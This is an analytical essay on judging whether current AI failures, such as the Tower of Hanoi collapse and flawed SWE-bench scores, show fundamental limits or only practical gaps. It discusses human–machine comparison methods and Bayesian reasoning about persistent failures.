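Some researchers think people notice these gaps only because they hold machines to an unfair standard. The San Diego academics Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks argued in Nature in February 2026 that machines already have human-level general intelligence. They have complained that tests demand perfection, and they define general intelligence as being competent enough in a wide enough range of areas. They reason that a machine doesn't have to be an expert in everything, since no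 person is.

Chen and colleagues argue that we should judge machines as we judge other people, by what they say and do. Language models can hold conversations, solve hard problems in many subjects and help with research. In a 2025 experiment by Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, participants exchanged messages with a person and a machine at the same time for five minutes, and they judged GPT-4.5 to be the human 73 percent of the time. Chen and colleagues also argue that intelligence doesn't require a capable body, since Stephen Hawking was plainly intelligent although he could barely move.

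A fair test must not ask more of a machine than of a person. An adult who invents a fact, fails a puzzle or can't draw is still generally intelligent. The mathematical results of 2026 have made it much harder to say that machines merely repeat what they have read.

Hendrycks and colleagues use a stricter definition, which requires a system to match a well-educated adult in all ten areas. GPT-5 fell well short of that standard, and its lack of long-term memory alone would have disqualified it. Chen and colleagues could correctly reply that Molaison was still intelligent after his surgery, but he needed other people to look after him for the rest of his life, so his case also shows how much an intelligent being can be unable to do.

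Current models have many more skills than any one person, but they are worse than people at learning new ones from experience. An adult who has never kept accounts or laid bricks could usually learn to do both reasonably well in a few years. A list of what people can do at one moment leaves out this ability to learn. To match people's range, a machine would need either to have most of the skills a person could learn or to be able to learn them when an employer asks.

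Bengio's claim covers almost everything people do, including physical work. Someone can accept that today's models are generally intelligent and still agree with him that they lack important human abilities. Hawking could rely on nurses, cooks and builders, but machines that can do nearly everything people do would have to do those jobs too.

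## What evidence would tell a missing ability from a fundamental limit?

When machines can't do something today, the cause could be a practical gap or a conceptual barrier, and the failures may look the same either way. A single success would refute the claim that no machine can do it, but no number of failures can prove that claim. Anyone arguing for a barrier therefore needs a proof, or at least an explanation of the failures that applies to every machine of the kind in question.

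A machine's failures can still be evidence of a barrier. How strong that evidence is depends on the exact claim and on what happens when people change the conditions in which the machine failed.

### What a claim of impossibility must specify

A testable claim that machines will never do something has to specify the kind of machine, the resources it may use and the task. "Machines will never understand medicine" is almost impossible to test, because whoever makes the claim can decide afterwards what counts as understanding. A testable claim would be that no language model, given only a patient's written notes, will ever diagnose rare diseases as accurately as a specialist with the same notes. A single model that matched the specialist would refute it. But even if the claim is true, a machine that can also question the patient and order tests might do as well as the specialist.

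To count against Bengio, the claim also needs evidence that people exceed the limit, which nobody has for the halting problem.

When a machine fails at a well-specified task, four questions help to diagnose the failure:

- Do people also fail under the same conditions?
- Does the failure shrink when the machine gets more computing power, memory or tools, or a new design?
- If a machine succeeds, does it still succeed on fresh tests?
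- Does anyone know what causes the failure, and would every machine of the stated kind share that cause?

### Knowing something and showing it

Psychologists have long had to work out what babies and animals know without being able to ask them. Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, recommends borrowing their distinction between competence, which is what a creature knows, and performance, which is what it does when tested. Babies stare longer at an object that seems to float than at one resting on a surface, so they apparently expect unsupported things to fall. They still drop their favourite toys as if they didn't know this, but that may just be because they have poor control of their hands.

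A fairer test can also confirm a difference. Chimpanzees raised among people don't learn to speak, but this could be because their vocal tracts can't make the right sounds. So researchers tried to teach sign language to a chimpanzee called Nim Chimpsky. He learned some words and short phrases but never the grammar.

Firestone applies the same reasoning to programs that label pictures. These programs have to pick from a fixed list of labels, and some confidently call a meaningless pattern of bars a crossword puzzle. When Firestone and a colleague made people choose from such labels for the same patterns, people agreed with the programs more often than chance would predict, even though these seem like mistakes no person would make. In another case, people's ability to recognise an object from a small patch of a picture dropped suddenly when the patch shrank below a critical size, while the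 programs got worse gradually. But the researchers had chosen the patches to suit people. With patches chosen to suit a program, its accuracy dropped just as suddenly.

One difference between people and machines remained even in a fair test. Nine convolutional networks did little or no better than chance at judging whether two shapes were the same. On one such problem, people needed six examples, while the best network had learned almost nothing from a million. Firestone concluded that these networks probably differed deeply from people. Three years later, Tartaglini, Feucht and colleagues (2023) found in *Deep Neural Networks Can Learn Generalizable Same-Different Visual Relations* that certain transformers, already trained on other pictures, could learn the relation and apply it almost perfectly to unfamiliar kinds of image. So even a deep failure in a fair test may be a limit of one approach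 rather than of machines in general.

Comparisons can also be unfair to machines by overstating what people can do. In *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence*, Buckner (2019) warns against "anthropofabulation", or scoring other minds against an inflated idea of human ability. If a chatbot misreads a contract, for instance, we should compare it with how well lawyers actually read contracts when they are busy.

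### The Tower of Hanoi

In June 2025, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple reported a failure that many people took for a barrier. *The Illusion of Thinking* tested *reasoning models*, language models that write out a long chain of thought before answering, on four puzzles that could be made harder without changing the rules.

The best known is the Tower of Hanoi. It has three pegs and a stack of n disks on the first, with the largest at the bottom. The aim is to move the stack to the third peg, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. To free the largest disk, you have to move the n − 1 smaller ones to the middle peg. You then move the largest disk and put the others back on top of it. Each extra disk doubles the number of moves and adds one, so the shortest solution takes 2^n − 1 moves, which is 31 for five disks, 255 for eight and 1,023 for ten.

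The models had to write out every move, and a program checked the list. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was nearly perfect with five disks, but the models' accuracy began to drop sharply at seven or eight and fell to almost zero with more. Near that point they also wrote less reasoning, although they had room for more. Giving them the algorithm didn't help. Shojaee and colleagues suggested that current approaches "may be encountering fundamental barriers to generalizable reasoning".

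Lawsen (2025) blamed the design of the tests in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a reply written largely by Claude Opus. At about ten tokens a move, a model limited to 64,000 tokens cannot write out the full Tower of Hanoi solution for 13 or more disks. Another puzzle, in which pairs of people must cross a river, has no solution for six or more pairs with a boat that holds three, but the models were still marked wrong for not finding one.

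In a revised version of their paper, Shojaee and colleagues removed the impossible crossings and the largest towers, but the main result held. With eight disks, the models typically made their first mistake at around move 40, long before they reached the token limit. Lawsen accepted that the collapse came too early for the token limit to explain it, and suggested that models cut their answers short to avoid long lists, but that can't explain a wrong move near the start.

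In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) asked Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time, so that length was less of an obstacle. It still began to fail at about eight disks. It easily solved the river puzzle with 100 pairs and a boat for four, but struggled with four or five pairs and a boat for three, where far fewer sequences of moves work. So the failures partly reflected a real weakness in the model, and a puzzle's size was a poor guide to its difficulty.

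### Does a sudden collapse mean a barrier?

In *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026) found abrupt drops in performance across nine puzzles in newer models too, including GPT-5 Pro. They reason that a model following an algorithm should get worse gradually as a puzzle grows, so a sudden collapse suggests it was only matching patterns.

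A formula in the same paper undermines this reasoning. If a model gets each move right with probability p, it solves a tower of n disks with a probability of about p^(2^n − 1). At 99 percent accuracy per move, it would succeed 73 percent of the time with five disks, 8 percent with eight and less than 1 percent with nine. The success rate collapses because each added disk roughly doubles the number of moves, even though the model is just as good at each move as before.

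The real pattern of errors seems to be more complicated. Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, found that independent mistakes with a fixed probability fit the data on long, repetitive tasks poorly. They propose that small errors in the attention step build up as the task gets longer, and that the model produces a wrong token once the total crosses a threshold. In a simple case of their formula, where errors can go in two directions, the accuracy is

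a = 1 − e^(−1/(rc²))

where c is the length of the task and r measures the noise. If r is 0.0001, accuracy is 98 percent for a task of 50 steps, 63 percent for 100, 22 percent for 200 and 6 percent for 400. Raju and Netrapalli tested the general formula on eight tasks with three models and about 200,000 prompts. It usually fitted well but failed completely in one case. A good fit doesn't prove that they have found the cause, but it shows that a collapse can come from ordinary noise.

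Engineers know how to build reliable systems from noisy parts. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) used a small model, GPT-4.1 mini, to solve the Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks. In each call, the model received the positions of the disks, the previous move and a general strategy, and produced one move. The system discarded answers that were too long or in the wrong format, and repeated the call until one answer had at least three more votes than any other.

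If the right answer comes up with probability p and has only one rival, it wins this vote with probability

1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^3)

If one answer in a thousand is wrong, the vote picks the wrong move about once in a billion times. The system would then have about a 99.9 percent chance of making all 1,048,575 moves correctly, compared with almost no chance without voting. These figures assume that mistakes are independent, which wasn't entirely true, but the system finished without an error.

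That one success shows that a system built on a language model can follow an algorithm through a very long task. But people supplied both the strategy and the division into single moves, so the result doesn't show that the system could have divided up an unfamiliar task itself.

Lawsen tried the simpler remedy of asking several models for a short program that prints the solution. In a small number of trials with 15 disks, the models nearly always succeeded. Shojaee and colleagues had ruled out such tools because they wanted to know how well the models reason unaided. That is a legitimate question, but Bengio's claim allows a machine to run code. It is also unclear how well people would do under the rules of the Apple test. Most could probably move eight real disks with enough time, but writing out 255 moves without a mistake, and with no disks to look at, is much harder.

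### A test that was too hard and too easy

Sometimes a model fails or passes a test because the test is flawed. SWE-bench Verified contains 500 programming problems taken from real bug reports in open-source software. A model gets the report and the code, and it succeeds if its fix passes hidden tests. Companies routinely reported their scores on it when they announced new models. In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* explained why the company had stopped reporting them.

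OpenAI examined 138 problems that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem. They found that 82 of them (59.4 percent) had serious flaws that made them extremely difficult or impossible even for the best programmer. In one, the hidden tests required a function called get_annotation, which the problem description never mentioned, so a correct fix that used another name would fail.

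The sample consisted of problems that were hard for o3, so the rate for all 500 is probably lower. Even so, 82 problems are 16.4 percent of the total, so a perfect programmer who could not guess the tests' unstated requirements might score only about 84 percent. The best model at the time scored 80.9 percent, so its remaining failures provided very little evidence about the limits of AI.

The score also overstated what models could do. The problems and their solutions had been online for years, and every leading model that OpenAI checked could reproduce some of them from memory. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that the reviewers considered almost impossible. In one of these, the tests required a parameter called edit_only that the description didn't clearly specify. In its chain of thought, the model correctly recalled that a later version of the software had introduced the parameter.

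The same score can therefore understate ability on some problems and overstate it on others, and the two errors may not cancel out. Landgrebe and Smith cite the audit as evidence against claims of rapid progress. They also cite the much lower scores, about 23 percent, that leading models first got on a replacement called SWE-Bench Pro, though they note that its tasks are harder. But they concede that a bad test doesn't show that an ability is absent, and that the audit doesn't support their claim that AGI is impossible.

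The replacement, SWE-Bench Pro, had problems too. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, the best score on the benchmark's public tasks rose from 23.3 to 80.3 percent in eight months, but about 30 percent of the tasks were broken. If both figures are right, the best model passed broken tasks that made up at least a tenth of the total. Some of the broken tasks had tests so lax that an incomplete fix could pass. OpenAI withdrew its advice to use the benchmark.

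### Tests with fresh material

Landgrebe and Smith propose continually renewed tests that developers never see during training. They predict that machines will fail these tests because they cannot cope with "token sequences that are absent from their training material". To their credit, this prediction can be tested. Read literally, it is already false, since the proofs of 2026 contain long arguments that nobody had written before. They presumably mean something broader, such as that machines cannot cope with situations that keep changing in ways the training material did not cover.

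The Apple study is a poor example of the failure they say it makes obvious. Shojaee and colleagues barred tools partly because standard solutions to the puzzles were probably in the models' training data. A model that fails at a puzzle that appeared often in its training data has trouble with carrying out steps rather than with novelty.

Renewed tests are still a good idea, because a machine that keeps passing them can't be relying on remembered answers. If it keeps failing while people succeed at the same new tasks, that would be some evidence for Landgrebe and Smith's view. But they also say they are confident that developers would learn to optimise for any test of this kind of reliability, which would mean the test they propose can't exist.

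Demis Hassabis has suggested a more dramatic test, which is to train a system only on what people knew in 1911 and see whether it could work out general relativity, the theory of gravity that Einstein completed in 1915. If the training material really stopped in 1911, the system couldn't succeed by recalling the answer. Examiners could also check its prediction of how far the Sun's gravity bends starlight. Einstein's 1911 calculation gave about half the value that his finished theory gives, so a system that arrived at the full value would have gone beyond its training material.

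Keeping later knowledge out would be hard. A scanned physics book from 1905 might have a preface from 1950, and the people asking the questions would know the answer and might hint at it. A system might also fail for lack of data, because there is far less text from before 1911 than developers use to train today's models.

Success would be very strong evidence that machines can make fundamental discoveries, but failure would be almost no evidence that they can't match people, because nearly every physicist alive in 1911 also failed to find the theory. A more informative test would use many cut-off dates and include modest discoveries that several scientists made independently. Researchers could then compare how often machines and people succeed.

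### What a counting horse can teach

The worry about hints is old. In the early 1900s, a horse in Berlin called Clever Hans seemed to do arithmetic by tapping out answers with his hoof. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst found that Hans usually failed when the questioner didn't know the answer or was out of his sight. Hans had learned to stop tapping when people made tiny, unconscious movements.

The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell regards the horse as a warning to people who test AI. In Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026), she proposes adapting the methods that psychologists use with babies and animals. She describes babies, animals and AI as kinds of "alien intelligence". Pfungst removed a possible clue but kept the task the same. A tester could do this with a programming problem by renaming everything in the code and planting a new bug of the same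 type. If a model's score falls sharply, the model was probably relying on memory. Experiments like the one with floating objects do the reverse, by removing an obstacle that might hide what a baby knows.

Such experiments are good for identifying the cause of a particular success or failure. They can't show that no future machine will do better, and Mitchell doesn't seem to think they can. *Reflections on AI from Melanie Mitchell, thinking human* (Riley, 2026) quotes her in an interview as doubting that language models "yet" have the kind of world model they need to handle novelty. She is agnostic about whether intelligence requires a body.

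Mitchell also thinks people's general intelligence depends more on their place in a society than on their individual minds. A doctor with a puzzling patient, for example, can read the literature and ask colleagues. For a fair comparison, a test that doesn't allow a machine such help shouldn't allow it to the doctor either.

### How much does a lasting failure count?

When nobody can find the cause of a failure, its persistence is still some evidence of a limit. Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for updating probabilities, gives a rough idea of how much. Suppose you think there is a 10 percent chance that a missing ability reflects a fundamental limit, and a 90 percent chance that it is a practical gap. Suppose also that engineers have a 60 percent chance of closing a practical gap in any given period, say three years. If the ability is still missing after n periods, the probability of a limit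 is

0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.4^n)

This gives about 22 percent after one period and 41 percent after two. If a machine ever acquires the ability, the probability drops to zero.

These numbers are only illustrative, and the result depends heavily on how quickly you expect engineers to close a practical gap:

| Chance of closing a practical gap per period | Probability of a limit after 1 period | After 2 periods | After 5 periods |
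|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 11% | 12% | 16% |
| 30% | 14% | 18% | 40% |
| 60% | 22% | 41% | 92% |
| 90% | 53% | 92% | over 99% |

Someone who expects fast progress should therefore treat a lasting failure as stronger evidence of a fundamental limit than someone who expects slow progress. This may be partly why people draw different conclusions from the same failures.

Nobody knows how quickly a practical gap will close, so a lasting failure is also evidence that it closes slowly. Suppose you start with a 10 percent probability of a fundamental limit, a 45 percent probability of an easy practical gap, and a 45 percent probability of a stubborn one. An easy gap has a 60 percent chance of closing per period, and a stubborn one has a 10 percent chance. If the ability is still missing after two periods, the probability of a limit is about 19 percent, compared with 41 percent if every practical gap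 were easy. The probability of a stubborn gap has risen to 68 percent, making it the most likely explanation.

The calculation also assumes that people keep trying. Few researchers worked on neural networks in the decade after *Perceptrons*, so the lack of progress in those years was very weak evidence about what such networks could do.
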